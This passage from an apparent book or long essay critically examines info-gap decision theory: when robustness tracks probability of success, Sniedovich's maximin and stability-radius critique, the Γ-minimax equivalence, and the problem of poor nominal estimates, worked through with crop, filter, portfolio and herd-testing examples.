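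The crossing can also move when the uncertainty is described differently. When Duncan and colleagues allow equal percentage errors in the number of filters and the casing impacts together, the curves cross at 46.4 millipoints instead of 39. A designer with a limit of 40 would choose aluminium in the earlier analysis and steel in this one, even though the requirement is the same. An analyst who reports a crossing should therefore also report how far it moves under other reasonable descriptions of the uncertainty.

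A flip is also a good reason to look for a third option. The grower could plant crop A on a quarter of her land and crop B on the rest. If both crops could have their worst yields together, dividing the land would not help, because every division has a robustness of 1 at a requirement of 7 tonnes. But if she has grounds for using an ellipsoid-bound model, which rules out that worst case, the divided field has a robustness of about 1.41 at the same requirement, well above that of either crop alone.

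### The case for using the whole curve

Ben-Haim answers the charge of arbitrariness by arguing that decision makers should examine the whole curve, not just one point. In his lecture notes, *Robustness and Opportuneness* (2020), he writes that info-gap theory "does not determine a unique 'rational decision'", and he treats robustness as a tool for exploring options. In *Info-Gap Theory* (2025), he describes the resolution of an innovation dilemma as "never unambiguous".

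Independent work gives this defence some support. In *Robust detection of exotic infectious diseases in animal herds*, Troffaes and Gosling model how many animals inspectors should test in an imported herd of 250 when they don't know the probability that an animal is infected. As the acceptable expected cost rises from 0.5 million to 4 million units, the most robust number of tests rises from 2 to 13. Troffaes and Gosling compare these choices with the results of imprecise probability theory, which uses a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. They prove that, under fairly mild conditions, no choice found by moving along the robustness curve is dominated, meaning that no alternative has a lower expected cost under every distribution in the set. In their example, this method also finds all the undominated choices. Varying the requirement therefore gives inspectors a list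 of defensible options, and Troffaes and Gosling recommend robustness curves for finding out how people want to trade cost against uncertainty.

The defence works against the complaint that the theory hides an arbitrary number, since anyone can see on the graph what a different number would imply. But it weakens the claim that the requirement settles the innovation dilemma. A grower who looks at both curves and then decides that 6.5 tonnes will do may be choosing how much yield to give up for more robustness, rather than discovering what she needs. To make that choice sensibly, she needs some idea of how likely the larger errors are.

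## When does more robustness mean a better chance of success?

If the more robust crop were always more likely to meet the grower's requirement, she could choose well without knowing how likely the larger errors are. The definition of robustness doesn't guarantee this link, because the calculation contains no probabilities. Ben-Haim's 2011 working paper, *When is Non-Probabilistic Robustness a Good Probabilistic Bet?*, gives three theorems about when a more robust choice is also more likely to succeed. The journal version is *Robust satisficing and the probability of survival* (Ben-Haim, 2014).

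The theorems assume that the unknown u has a true probability distribution, although the decision maker doesn't know what it is. An option's probability of success is the probability that it meets the requirement:

P(q, r) = Prob[ R(q, u) ≥ r ]

Two options have the proxy property at requirement r when

ĥ(q₁, r) > ĥ(q₂, r) if and only if P(q₁, r) > P(q₂, r)

A proxy theorem gives conditions under which one option is more robust than another if and only if it is more likely to succeed. Under these conditions, the decision maker could maximize her chance of success by maximizing robustness, even though she couldn't calculate either option's probability. Ben-Haim (2024) writes in *The Optimizer's Curse* that robustness has this property "under fairly general conditions".

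### The two crops as gambles

At a requirement of 5 tonnes, crop A has a robustness of 1.67 and crop B has 3. Suppose that each yield follows a normal distribution, with the forecast as the mean and the error scale as the standard deviation. The requirement is then 1.67 standard deviations below A's mean and 3 below B's, so A succeeds with a probability of about 0.952 and B with about 0.999. A grower who trusted the forecasts and planted A would fall short about one season in 21, compared with one in 740 for B. The rankings by robustness and by probability of success both switch at 7 tonnes, where each crop has a robustness of 1 and a success probability of 0.841. Above 7 tonnes, A is better on both measures.

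Now suppose that B's true mean is 6 tonnes, lower than forecast. B's robustness is still 3, because the agronomist calculates it from the forecast. But the requirement is only one standard deviation below the true mean, so B's success probability falls to about 0.841 and A is more likely to succeed. If everything else about the crops stays the same, robustness and success probability rank them the same way only while B's true mean is above 6.67 tonnes.

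A poor choice of error scale can also make the ranking by robustness differ from the ranking by probability of success. If the agronomist had measured both crops' errors in steps of one tonne, A would have a robustness of 5 and B a robustness of 3, but B would still be more likely to succeed, with a probability of 0.999 compared with 0.952 for A.

When both forecasts fall short of the requirement, robustness can't distinguish between the options. For a grower who needs 11 tonnes, both crops have zero robustness, although with the original means A would succeed about 37% of the time and B about 0.1%. Ben-Haim's theorems therefore cover only options with positive robustness.

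### Success sets

An option's success set contains every value of the unknown at which the option meets the requirement. In *Review # 10* (2009), Sniedovich uses these sets to prove that a more robust option is not always more likely to succeed. He was responding to a paper in which Ben-Haim and three colleagues hypothesized that one could use robustness analysis to select diagnostic thresholds for diabetes according to their probability of success.

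Suppose the less robust option succeeds at some values where the more robust option fails. If the true distribution puts all its probability on those values, the less robust option is certain to succeed and the other is certain to fail. Ben-Haim makes much the same point in an appendix to the working paper, so the two sides agree that a proxy theorem needs conditions.

Sniedovich's proof also shows that the theorem holds for every possible distribution only if the more robust option's success set contains all of the other option's success set. If it leaves out even a small part, some distribution gives the less robust option the better chance of success.

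### One unknown shared by every option

The simplest of Ben-Haim's theorems (Proposition 2 in the working paper) covers a case in which one success set always contains the other. The unknown is a single number, and raising it either improves performance for every option or worsens it for every option. The choice of option affects neither the true distribution nor the info-gap model, and the info-gap sets must expand without sudden jumps.

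The two oil filters that Duncan and colleagues compared meet these conditions when the only unknown is how many filters an engine will use in its life. With a limit of 40 millipoints, the steel design is safe up to 21.5 filters and the aluminium design up to 23.7. Any number that is safe for steel is therefore also safe for aluminium, so steel cannot be more likely to succeed, whatever the probability distribution of the number of filters used.

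The general proof follows the same reasoning. Suppose the reward rises with u, and let b(q) be the break-even value, the smallest u at which option q meets the requirement. As the horizon grows, the lowest u in the info-gap set falls from the estimate, and q's robustness is the largest horizon at which this lowest u is still at least b(q). A more robust option must therefore have a lower break-even value, so it succeeds whenever the less robust option does, and possibly at other times too.

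The "if and only if" in the proxy property can still fail because of ties. If no engine ever uses 22 or 23 filters, the two designs are equally likely to stay within the limit, even though the aluminium one is more robust. In *Lecture Notes on Robust-Satisficing Behavior*, Ben-Haim (2020) allows for ties by claiming only that the more robust option is at least as likely to succeed.

But the version in the lecture notes also omits the condition that performance moves in one direction, and the theorem is false without it. The notes give the size of a forecast error as an example. Suppose a forecaster must predict a river's level to within 5 centimetres, and her best estimate is 50 centimetres. A forecast of 50 has a robustness of 5 centimetres, while a forecast of 53 has a robustness of only 2. If the true level always lies between 56 and 58, the forecast of 53 always succeeds and the forecast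 of 50 always fails. The forecasting example in the 2011 paper avoids this problem because it limits errors in only one direction.

Sniedovich makes a different objection, that nobody needs an info-gap model in the cases where a proxy theorem holds. In *Review # 30* (2011), he examines a theorem that Ben-Haim and the engineer Scott Cogan proved for models of a vibrating system. The reward is f(q) − g(u), where q is the option and u is the unknown, so the option with the largest f(q) succeeds whenever any other option does. An analyst can find that option without an estimate of u or a family of nested sets, and Sniedovich calls the problem trivial.

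He is right that the info-gap model adds little here. If the designers had estimated 12 filters instead of 17, each design would tolerate five more extra filters, and aluminium would still be more robust. But the filter comparison is still useful. Steel has the lower predicted impact, so a designer who simply trusted the estimate would choose it. Comparing 21.5 with 23.7 filters leads anyone who has to stay below 40 millipoints to choose aluminium instead. The designers could make this correction by setting a requirement, which is the satisficing half of robust satisficing, without measuring distance from an estimate.

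### Different unknowns with similar errors

The crops don't fit the shared-unknown theorem, because each has its own yield with its own distribution. Ben-Haim's standardization theorem (Proposition 3) covers some problems of this kind. It requires a formula that converts each option's unknown into a score, where higher values of the unknown give higher scores and the scores have the same distribution for every option. A common formula is

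score = (u − mean) / standard deviation

The info-gap model has to use the same formula, so that horizon h allows exactly those values whose scores lie between −h and h. For a reward that rises with u, the lowest score that meets the requirement is then −ĥ, and

P(q, r) = Prob( score ≥ −ĥ )

A larger ĥ admits more scores, so it can't reduce the probability of success. The decision maker doesn't need to know how the scores are distributed, only that the distribution is the same for all the options. With the crop forecasts as centres and the error scales as units, several distributions give the same ranking at 5 tonnes:

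| Distribution of the scores | Success probability of crop A | Success probability of crop B |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.952 | 0.999 |
| Uniform | 0.981 | 1 |
| Cauchy | 0.828 | 0.898 |
| Shifted exponential | 1 | 1 |

Ben-Haim includes the Cauchy distribution to show that the method can work even when a distribution has no mean or standard deviation. The Cauchy has neither because its extreme values are so common, so the formula needs a different centre and unit. The exponential case produces another tie, because neither crop ever yields less than 7 tonnes. B is never more likely to fail than the other crop, but its chance of failure ranges from zero to about 10%. A grower can use the theorem to decide which crop is safer, but not whether 5 tonnes is safe enough.

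Forecast errors have to be alike when each is measured on its own scale. The forecasts can be wrong if they are wrong in the same way. Suppose both true means are one error scale below the forecasts, so both are 7 tonnes. With normal yields, A's success probability falls to 0.748 and B's to 0.977, but B still ranks higher. The errors are no longer alike when B's mean alone is two error scales too low, as in the earlier example.

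Having the right mean and standard deviation is not enough either. Suppose A's yields are still normal, but a blight cuts B's yield to 4 tonnes in one year out of 17, and B yields 8.25 tonnes in every other year. B's mean is still 8 and its standard deviation is still 1, so its robustness is still 3. But its success probability is 16/17, or about 0.941, which is lower than A's.

The theorem gives analysts a standard that the info-gap axioms don't provide for choosing error scales. An error of a given number of steps should be equally probable for every option. An agronomist who sets the scales this way has made a judgement about probability, though a much less detailed one than a full distribution.

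### What coherence means

Ben-Haim's most general theorem (Proposition 1) allows both the info-gap model and the true distribution to depend on the option in almost any way. The unknown must still be a single number, and performance must change in only one direction as that number increases. The main condition is "coherence" between the info-gap model and the true distribution. This is unrelated to the older use of the word in probability theory, where it means that a person's degrees of belief are consistent.

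Suppose again that the reward rises with the unknown, and write v(h, q) for the lowest value that option q's info-gap model allows at horizon h. The difference v(h, q) − b(q) is a safety margin. It shows how far the worst value is above the break-even value, and it shrinks as the horizon grows. The model and the distribution are coherent for two options if one of them has both

- a higher probability that the unknown reaches its break-even value, and
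- a larger safety margin, both at its own robustness and at the other option's robustness.

For the crops, the break-even value is the required 5 tonnes. B has the larger margin at both horizons. At a horizon of 1.67, A's margin is zero and B's is 1.33 tonnes, and at 3, A's is −4 tonnes and B's is zero. With the original normal distributions, B also has the higher probability of success, so the model and the distribution are coherent. If B's true mean is 6, its margins don't change, but A now has the higher probability of success, so the two are no longer coherent.

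To prove the theorem, Ben-Haim first shows that an option's safety margin is zero at its own robustness, where the worst value just meets the requirement. If B has the larger margin at A's robustness, where A's margin is zero, then B's margin there is positive and B can tolerate a larger horizon. Conversely, if B is more robust, its margin is still positive when A's reaches zero, and A's is already negative when B's reaches zero. B is therefore more robust exactly when it has the larger margin at both horizons.

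The probability condition needs no such proof, because the probability of reaching the break-even value is the probability of success. Coherence therefore means that one option is both more robust and more likely to succeed, which, apart from ties, restates the proxy property. The theorem is correct, but it doesn't identify an independent fact that would make the two rankings agree. It is mainly useful as a step towards the shared-unknown and standardization theorems, whose conditions an analyst can sometimes check in another way.

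Ben-Haim describes coherence as a weak overlap in information between the info-gap model and the distribution. One of his examples suggests that even this description is too strong. Increasing the decision variable concentrates the true distribution but widens the sets in the info-gap model, so the model reverses the decision's effect on uncertainty. The two are still coherent if the decision improves performance enough to outweigh this error. Coherence can therefore hold for reasons that have little to do with how well the model describes the uncertainty.

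### From many payoffs to one total

Most practical problems involve several unknowns, while all three theorems in the working paper require one. Ben-Haim's answer is to combine them, and his main example is an investor choosing among risky assets. She buys the assets now and spends their total payoff in a second period. Each payoff is uncertain, but her reward depends on them only through the total

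c = x₁u₁ + x₂u₂ + … + x_N u_N

where xᵢ is the amount of asset i she buys and uᵢ is its payoff per unit. More spending always gives her more utility, so the reward rises with c, and this one number can serve as the unknown. If payoffs arrive over many periods, Ben-Haim instead combines the utility from all the later periods into one discounted sum.

An analyst can always find a single uncertain number that the reward rises with, because the reward itself is such a number. But the total reward has a different distribution for each portfolio, even if the investor's choices don't affect the assets. The shared-unknown theorem therefore no longer applies, and the analyst has to establish coherence for the total rewards.

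Ben-Haim does this with an ellipsoid-bound model. If W is the inverse of the matrix V that shapes the ellipsoid, c̃ is the predicted total and b is the total the investor needs, then

ĥ = (c̃ − b) / √(xᵀWx)

If the payoffs are normal, the total is normal too, and the probability of success rises with

(μ − b) / √(xᵀΣx)

where μ is the true mean of the total and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each payoff varies and how the payoffs vary together. The two formulas match if the estimated payoffs equal the true means and W equals Σ. Ben-Haim points out that an exact match isn't necessary, and that infinitely many info-gap models near this one are also coherent. That is true for two portfolios with clearly different chances of success, but an infinite number of models can still lie within a very small distance.

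In the earlier investor example, a small error in one estimate can reverse the ranking of the two portfolios. The investor puts in 100 and needs at least 100 back. The 80/20 split has a robustness of 0.22 and the even split has 0.18. If the payoffs are normal and the info-gap model matches them exactly, their success probabilities are 0.588 and 0.571. But if the first asset's true mean payoff is 1.04 per unit instead of the predicted 1.10, the probability falls to 0.546 for the 80/20 split, which depends more on that asset, and to 0.550 for the even split. The ranking reverses once the true mean is below 1.05, about 5% less than predicted.

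For closer competitors, an even smaller error is enough. If the first asset's mean payoff is off by about 0.003, a 79/21 split can be more likely to succeed than 80/20. The probabilities for such similar portfolios differ very little, so the investor loses little by choosing the wrong one. But for the most robust portfolio to have the highest probability of success, it must beat every competitor, including the closest ones. With normally distributed payoffs and a free choice of split, even a small error in one mean usually makes some other portfolio more likely to succeed.

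### How strict are the conditions?

Lior Davidovitch studied proxy theorems in a 2009 doctoral thesis at the Technion, *Strategic Interactions Under Severe Uncertainty*. In a passage quoted in Sniedovich's *Review # 30*, Davidovitch found the definition in Ben-Haim's 2007 work very restrictive and wrote that, with several unknowns, "strong proxy theorems are expected to be very rare". Davidovitch then set out to prove that even a weaker definition fails for a wide family of common problems. Ben-Haim's working paper cites the thesis as showing that proxy theorems need "very strict conditions".

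The two portfolios show why more robustness may not mean a better chance of success when there are several unknowns. If the first asset pays 1.2 per unit and the second pays 0.5, the 80/20 split returns 106 and the even split returns 85, so only the 80/20 split meets the requirement of 100. If the payoffs are 0.7 and 1.5, the 80/20 split returns 86 and the even split returns 110, so only the even split meets it. Each portfolio succeeds in some cases where the other fails, so neither success set contains the other. This is normal with two or more unknowns, but it can't happen when the options share a single unknown and their success sets extend in the same direction.

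Ben-Haim says he aimed for conditions strict enough to prove a theorem and loose enough to cover many important decisions, and he finds examples in finance, monetary policy and contract design. But combining several unknowns into one doesn't remove the difficulty that Davidovitch found. The portfolios' success sets still cross after the investor adds up the payoffs, so she still needs to know something about the joint distribution to tell which portfolio is more likely to succeed. The conditions are "fairly general" in the sense that analysts can write many kinds of problem in the required form, but they will less often have reason to believe that the rankings agree.

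### Is the argument circular?

Ben-Haim presents the proxy theorems as useful to people who don't know the true distribution, but coherence depends partly on that distribution. He himself asks how someone could choose a coherent info-gap model without knowing the probabilities. Sniedovich argues in *Review # 10* that a local calculation around a poor estimate can match a ranking by probability only if strong assumptions connect the two.

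Using the coherence theorem as a reason to trust a particular robustness ranking is circular. To verify coherence for crops A and B, the grower would have to establish which crop is more likely to yield 5 tonnes, and once she knew that, she could plant that crop without calculating any robustness. The proofs themselves aren't circular, since a theorem can have a condition that nobody can check.

One of Ben-Haim's examples has this problem in a less obvious form. An employer wants a worker to accept a contract, but doesn't know exactly how the worker values the possible outcomes or how likely those outcomes are. Ben-Haim shows that the info-gap model is coherent with normal, Cauchy and gamma distributions, but in all three cases he assumes that the contract stretches the true distribution by the same factor as the info-gap sets. The rankings by robustness and by chance of success agree because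 he has assumed that the model correctly describes how the uncertainty changes from one contract to another.

Ben-Haim's central-bank example is better evidence. The bank raises interest rates to keep inflation below a ceiling. Its info-gap model leaves out any effect of the interest rate on the uncertainty, but Ben-Haim assumes that the spread of the true distribution grows in proportion to the rate. Despite this error in the model, the higher rate is both more robust and more likely to succeed under all three families of distributions. If the spread instead grew with the square of the rate, a higher rate could be more robust but less likely to succeed.

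Ben-Haim's main reply is that coherence requires much less information than a full distribution. The crop example supports this, because under the other assumptions the agronomist needs to know only that B's mean yield is above 6.67 tonnes, not the exact mean or how often each yield occurs. Ben-Haim adds that people and animals could arrive at coherent models by trial and error, because those who have them survive more often, but that doesn't help someone making a decision for the first time.

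The reply works best when there is a reason to expect coherence that doesn't depend on knowing which option is more likely to succeed. In the oil filter example, both designs face the same number of filter changes, so we can expect coherence without knowing anything about the distribution. Standardization can also provide a reason. If the agronomist forecasts both crops by the same method and sets each error scale from that method's past record, she has some reason to think that the scaled errors will look alike.

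But that record is evidence about probabilities, and in an innovation dilemma one option has little or no record. In the farmer's original choice of seed, the error scale for the new variety was a guess, and nobody could say whether an error of two steps was as likely for it as for the familiar seed. The familiar seed could tolerate more steps of error, but that alone gave the farmer no reason to think it more likely to produce the six tonnes she needed.

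## Is info-gap theory worst-case analysis under another name?

Robust satisficing and Wald's maximin rule both judge options by their worst rewards. Yet Ben-Haim's 2006 book describes info-gap theory as "radically different from all current theories of decision under uncertainty". In *The Art and Science of Modeling Decision-Making Under Severe Uncertainty*, Sniedovich (2007) quotes this claim, notes that neither edition of the book discusses maximin, and proves that finding the most robust option is itself a maximin problem. If he is right, decades of work on maximin, including criticism of it, may also apply to info-gap theory.

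### Sniedovich's theorem

Decision theorists often describe maximin as a game against an imaginary opponent called Nature. The decision maker picks a decision d from a set D. Nature sees it and picks a state s from a set S(d), making the payoff f(d, s) as small as possible. The maximin decision solves

max over d in D of ( min over s in S(d) of f(d, s) )

Nature's choices can depend on the decision. Sniedovich gives the example of four envelopes, only one of which you may open. One contains either 201 or 202 Australian dollars. Another contains either 2 dollars or one of five sums between about 100,000 and 500 million dollars. Of the other two, one could contain as little as 10 dollars and the other as little as 200. The maximin choice is the envelope with at least 201 dollars, since no other guarantees as much.

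To put info-gap theory in this form, Sniedovich treats the horizon as part of the decision. The grower names both a crop q and a horizon h, and Nature then picks any value u from U(h). The payoff is

f(q, h, u) = h if R(q, u) ≥ r, and 0 otherwise

The grower thus scores the horizon she named if the crop meets her requirement, and nothing if it doesn't. The proof has three steps.

1. Fix the crop and the horizon. If every value in U(h) meets the requirement, the payoff is h whatever Nature does. If any value misses it, Nature picks that value and the payoff is 0.
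2. Keep the crop and vary the horizon. The worst payoff rises with h as long as the whole set meets the requirement, then drops to 0 and stays there because the sets are nested. Its highest value is therefore ĥ(q, r), the crop's robustness.
3. Compare the crops. The one with the highest worst payoff is the one with the greatest robustness, which is also the robust-satisficing choice.

For a grower who needs 5 tonnes per hectare, some of the possible decisions are:

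| Crop and horizon named | Worst yield (tonnes per hectare) | Worst payoff |
|---|---|---|
| A, 1 | 7 | 1 |
| A, 1.67 | 5 | 1.67 |
| A, 2 | 4 | 0 |
| B, 2 | 6 | 2 |
| B, 3 | 5 | 3 |
| B, 4 | 4 | 0 |

The best decision is crop B with a horizon of 3, and 3 is crop B's robustness.

Sniedovich assumes that every option meets the requirement when the estimate is exactly right. Without that assumption, the payoffs can fail to distinguish between options. If the grower needs 10 tonnes, every decision has a worst payoff of 0, even though crop A is predicted to yield enough and crop B isn't. *Anatomy of a Misguided Maximin/Minimax Formulation of Info-Gap's Robustness Model* (Sniedovich, 2008) gives another version of the payoff in which missing the requirement scores minus infinity. Crop A with a horizon of zero then scores 0 and every other decision scores minus infinity, so the grower plants A.

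The theorem is correct, but fitting a rule into the maximin form doesn't by itself show much. Maximizing expected value fits too, if Nature has only one state to choose from and the payoff is the expected value. Nobody would call that worst-case analysis, because Nature has no choice to make. In Sniedovich's version of info-gap theory, however, Nature searches U(h) for a value at which the crop fails, and Ben-Haim's definition of robustness requires the same search. The unusual part is the payoff, which is measured in units of h instead of tonnes.

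### Robustness as a stability radius

Robustness also matches the stability radius, a measure that mathematicians were using in the 1960s. It is the size of the largest ball around a nominal point in which a required property holds everywhere. Sniedovich (2022), in *Review 3-2022*, collects early uses of the idea. In 1962 Milne and Reynolds used the term for the radius of the largest circle around the origin inside which a formula for solving differential equations numerically remains stable. In 1987 Zlobec described the stability radius as a measure of how far one can strain an engineering or economic system before it starts to break down. By then, control theorists had begun using stability radii to measure how large a disturbance a system can tolerate.

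In info-gap theory, the nominal point is the estimate, and the property that must hold is that the option meets the requirement. If the grower needs 4 tonnes from crop A, the stability radius and the robustness are both 2. In general, ĥ(q, r) is the largest h for which U(h) fits inside the option's success set.

The word "ball" has to cover more than spheres, because an info-gap model may use ellipsoids or sets of functions, and the axioms don't require the sets to keep the same shape as they grow. Sniedovich allows for this by accepting any nested family of neighbourhoods that meets some basic regularity conditions. One can then measure a value's distance from the estimate as the smallest horizon at which the model includes that value.

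A stability radius describes a single option. A robust satisficer also compares the radii of several options and chooses the option with the largest, a step that has its own counterpart in optimization. *A unified approach to inverse robust optimization problems* (2021) distinguishes the stability radius of a fixed solution from a "resilience radius", which is the radius of the largest ball of scenarios that one can make safe by choosing among solutions.

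*A bird's view of info-gap decision theory* (Sniedovich, 2010) presents the maximin and stability-radius results together. Even so, the literatures on info-gap and stability radius still rarely overlap. When Sniedovich searched Google Scholar in January 2022, "stability radius" returned 4,050 results, but only 15 of them also contained "info-gap". Most of those 15 led to his own writing.

### Does a worst case exist?

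Ben-Haim's best-known reply is that info-gap theory has no worst case, because there is usually no largest set. In a passage quoted in *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* (2010), he is more cautious: "While there may be a worst case, one cannot know what it is". He adds that nobody should base a policy on guesses about it.

There is no worst case over the whole family of sets if they grow without limit, but Sniedovich's theorem only needs a worst case within each set U(h), and Ben-Haim's formula for robustness includes it as a minimum over that set. Crop A's worst yield at a horizon of 2, for example, is 4 tonnes, even though it has no worst yield over all horizons. An info-gap analysis therefore repeats worst-case analysis on larger and larger sets until the option fails.

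The reply works better as a reminder that a robust satisficer, unlike someone who applies maximin directly to yields, doesn't have to say how large the errors could be.

### When the two rules disagree

In an FAQ, Ben-Haim (2010) argues that robust satisficing and worst-case analysis are different rules because they can lead to different decisions, and he gives a case in which they do.

The two crops illustrate his point. Suppose the grower knows the horizon is 2, meaning each forecast could be wrong by up to two steps. Crop A could then yield as little as 4 tonnes and crop B as little as 6, so a maximin analyst would pick B. But if the grower needs 7.5 tonnes, crop A has a robustness of 0.83 and crop B only 0.5. Using robust satisficing, she would pick A, even though she and the analyst agree about how large the errors could be.

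Neither crop guarantees 7.5 tonnes at that horizon. Ben-Haim thinks such situations are very common, and argues that the grower should prefer the crop that meets her need over the wider range of errors. If the two crops' errors are distributed alike when measured in steps, he is right that she is more likely to get her 7.5 tonnes from A. If yields are normally distributed around the forecasts, her chance of success is about 80% with A and 69% with B. But A could leave her 3.5 tonnes short, compared with 1.5 for B. Crop A makes sense if she would lose the farm after any shortfall, and B may make more sense if each missing tonne adds to the harm.

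The rules can also disagree when both crops are safe:

| Known horizon | Required yield (tonnes per hectare) | Maximin choice | Robust-satisficing choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | B | B |
| 2 | 7.5 | B | A |
| 0.5 | 7.5 | A | A |
| 0.5 | 6 | A | B |

In the last row, the grower needs 6 tonnes and knows that neither forecast is wrong by more than half a step. Crop A guarantees 8.5 tonnes and crop B guarantees 7.5. Robust satisficing still picks B, because B would meet the requirement with up to two steps of error and A with only 1.33. The grower would give up a tonne of guaranteed yield for protection against errors that she knows can't happen. Ben-Haim could fairly answer that she doesn't need info-gap theory if she knows this much. But the decision maker in his own example also knows the horizon, so that example isn't the best argument for the theory.

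Ben-Haim more usefully asks whether a decision maker is more confident about the possible size of the errors or about the outcome she needs. A farmer with a loan to repay may know the required yield to the nearest tonne but have no idea how wrong a forecast for a new seed could be. Maximin at a fixed horizon is better suited to an engineer who buys parts with a guaranteed tolerance, who may have a firm limit on the error but only a vague idea of how much performance is enough.

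### Two meanings of "equivalent"

Ben-Haim accepts that an observer can always describe a robust satisficer as someone using maximin, and calls this the modeller's equivalence. An economist who sees the grower plant crop A can explain the choice by assuming that the grower used maximin and believed the horizon was 0.5. Any other horizon below 1 would also explain it, since A has the better worst yield at all of them. The economist can also describe a maximin grower who plants B as a robust satisficer who needs 6 tonnes.

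The grower herself can't choose her beliefs this way. If she thinks the forecasts could be wrong by two steps, she can't decide to believe they could be wrong by only half a step to get a better guarantee. With a horizon of 2 and a requirement of 7.5 tonnes, she has to choose between the maximin advice to plant B and the robust-satisficing advice to plant A. Ben-Haim says the choice between the two rules depends on the decision maker's preference.

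In *Anatomy of a Misguided Maximin/Minimax Formulation*, Sniedovich objects that this compares info-gap theory with the wrong maximin model. He was answering a 2008 working paper in which Davidovitch and Ben-Haim fixed the horizon in advance and left the requirement out of the minimax problem. Wald's rule requires neither step, and Sniedovich's own version lets the decision maker choose the horizon and puts the requirement into the payoff. He argues that failing to find a match in one restricted model doesn't show that no maximin model matches info-gap theory.

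Sniedovich is logically right that a difference from one maximin model can't show that info-gap theory differs from all of them. But his theorem doesn't remove the grower's choice between A and B. One grower may want the highest guaranteed yield at a known horizon, while another wants 7.5 tonnes guaranteed under as large an error as possible. Both are solving maximin problems, but with different payoffs, so they can plant different crops even if they agree on every fact about them.

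### Matching each requirement to a horizon

*Robust detection of exotic infectious diseases in animal herds* contains an equivalence that keeps the payoff in its original units. In it, Troffaes and Gosling compare info-gap theory with Γ-minimax, a rule for a decision maker who has a set of probability distributions, Γ, and can't say which is right. She finds each option's highest expected loss over the set and picks the option with the lowest such loss. When outcomes are stated as rewards, the rule is called Γ-maximin, and she picks the option whose lowest expected reward is highest.

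Troffaes and Gosling use nested sets of probability distributions, M(h), that grow with the horizon h. In the simplest case, M(h) contains every distribution that gives no probability to values outside U(h). The lowest expected reward is then the worst reward in U(h), because one of the distributions puts all its probability on the worst value. Ordinary maximin at horizon h is therefore a special case of their approach.

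Let V(h) be the best guarantee available at horizon h, meaning the highest value that any option can achieve for its lowest expected reward over M(h). Troffaes and Gosling prove that the robust-satisficing options for requirement r are exactly the Γ-maximin options at horizon h if

- V(h) = r, so the best guarantee at that horizon just meets the requirement, and
- V starts to fall at a positive rate as soon as the horizon grows beyond h.

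The proof is short. Beyond h, the best guarantee is below r, so no option has robustness greater than h. At h, the options that still guarantee r are the ones with the best guarantee, so they are both the most robust options and the Γ-maximin options.

The best guaranteed yield is 10 − 3h tonnes, from crop A, up to a horizon h of 1, and 8 − h, from crop B, after that. A requirement of 7.5 tonnes therefore corresponds to a horizon of 0.83, where info-gap and maximin both pick A. A requirement of 6 corresponds to a horizon of 2, where both pick B. The rules disagree in Ben-Haim's example because he combines a requirement of 7.5 with a horizon of 2 rather than the corresponding 0.83.

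The conditions can fail, and then either rule may be the more sensible one. Suppose a buyer pays 1,000 euros for any yield of at least 6 tonnes and nothing for less, and the reward is the payment. At a horizon of 1, both crops guarantee the full payment, so maximin treats them as equal. But crop B tolerates two steps of error and crop A only 1.33. Troffaes and Gosling think any reasonable person would follow info-gap theory in a case like this. In another of their examples, one option has a better worst outcome than the other at every horizon, but both worst outcomes drop suddenly below the requirement just after a horizon of 1. The options are therefore equally robust, and info-gap theory can't rank one above the other. In this case, they prefer Γ-minimax.

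### Ten tests for a herd of 250

In the herd example, the inspectors pay 1,000(m − 1)² units to test m animals, so ten tests cost 81,000. Destroying the herd after a positive result costs 100,000, and letting an infected herd through costs 10 million. The info-gap model allows every infection probability from zero up to h.

If the inspectors will accept an expected cost of up to 3 million, the most robust choice is to test ten animals. This keeps them within the limit as long as the infection probability is no higher than 0.001479, or about one animal in 676. By the theorem, Γ-minimax gives the same answer if the inspectors consider every distribution over infection probabilities up to that figure. The worst distribution puts all its weight on 0.001479, and testing ten animals has the lowest expected cost at that probability.

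A Bayesian analysis can also lead to ten tests. When Troffaes and Gosling use a prior distribution with a mean infection probability of 0.0016, ten tests have the lowest expected cost, almost exactly 3 million. They don't find the agreement surprising, since both analyses assume similarly extreme uncertainty. With a mean of 0.0002, the Bayesian analysis leads to two tests.

In the same example, at a horizon of 0.001479, any number of tests from one to ten is undominated. Info-gap theory and Γ-minimax both select ten, the most cautious of these options. An inspector who thought most herds were healthy could defend three tests without contradicting anything in the model.

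### What the equivalence settles

Sniedovich's results mostly settle the argument about originality. The robustness calculation has the form of a maximin problem and gives a stability radius, so it wasn't radically different from what came before. Ben-Haim's later descriptions are more modest. In *The Mobile Radius of Stability Theorem*, Sniedovich quotes him as saying that info-gap theory is "related to robust-control and min-max methods", but different from them, and calls this a significant improvement on the earlier claim. Ben-Haim can still claim credit for building a general decision method around the calculation, with negotiable requirements and curves that show how much robustness must be given up to meet each one. Opportuneness also falls outside the maximin theorem, because it depends on the best value in each set instead of the worst.

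Ben-Haim accepts that the equivalence also has a practical benefit. An analyst with software that finds the worst reward at a given horizon can use it to calculate robustness. She tries a horizon, raises it if the worst reward meets the requirement, and lowers it if not. Because the worst reward never improves as the horizon grows, she can halve the remaining interval at each step. Troffaes and Gosling point to a 2006 study of nature reserves by Moilanen and colleagues that had already solved an info-gap problem through its minimax counterpart.

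But knowing that a rule is a kind of maximin isn't enough to decide whether to follow it. The usual complaint about maximin is that it is too cautious, as when it picks the envelope that guarantees 201 dollars over one that might contain millions. That complaint doesn't automatically apply to robust satisficers, who can be bolder by setting a higher requirement. Maximin's success in other fields doesn't show that info-gap advice is good either, because that advice also depends on the estimate, the error scales and the requirement. Sniedovich objects to info-gap theory's reliance on a single, possibly poor estimate, not to its use of maximin.

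## What happens when the starting estimate is badly wrong?

The robustness calculation starts from the nominal estimate, so it is most useful when that estimate is close to the truth. Under severe uncertainty the estimate may be little more than a guess, and an option that is safe for every value near it may fail almost everywhere else. In *Fooled by Local Robustness*, Sniedovich (2012) argues that this kind of robustness, which he calls local, is unsuitable when the estimate is poor, the range of possibilities is vast, and nobody can say which values are more likely.

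In an invented example, a grower has to choose between two more varieties, C and D, without knowing the season's rainfall. The forecast is 500 millimetres, but anything from 0 to 1,000 is possible. Variety C yields enough if rainfall is between 400 and 600 millimetres, and variety D if it is between 450 and 1,000. C has a robustness of 100 millimetres and D has 50, so a robust satisficer plants C. But C succeeds over only 200 millimetres of the possible range, while D succeeds over 550.

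The choice is also sensitive to the forecast. With a forecast of 525 millimetres the two varieties are equally robust, and at 550 D is twice as robust as C.

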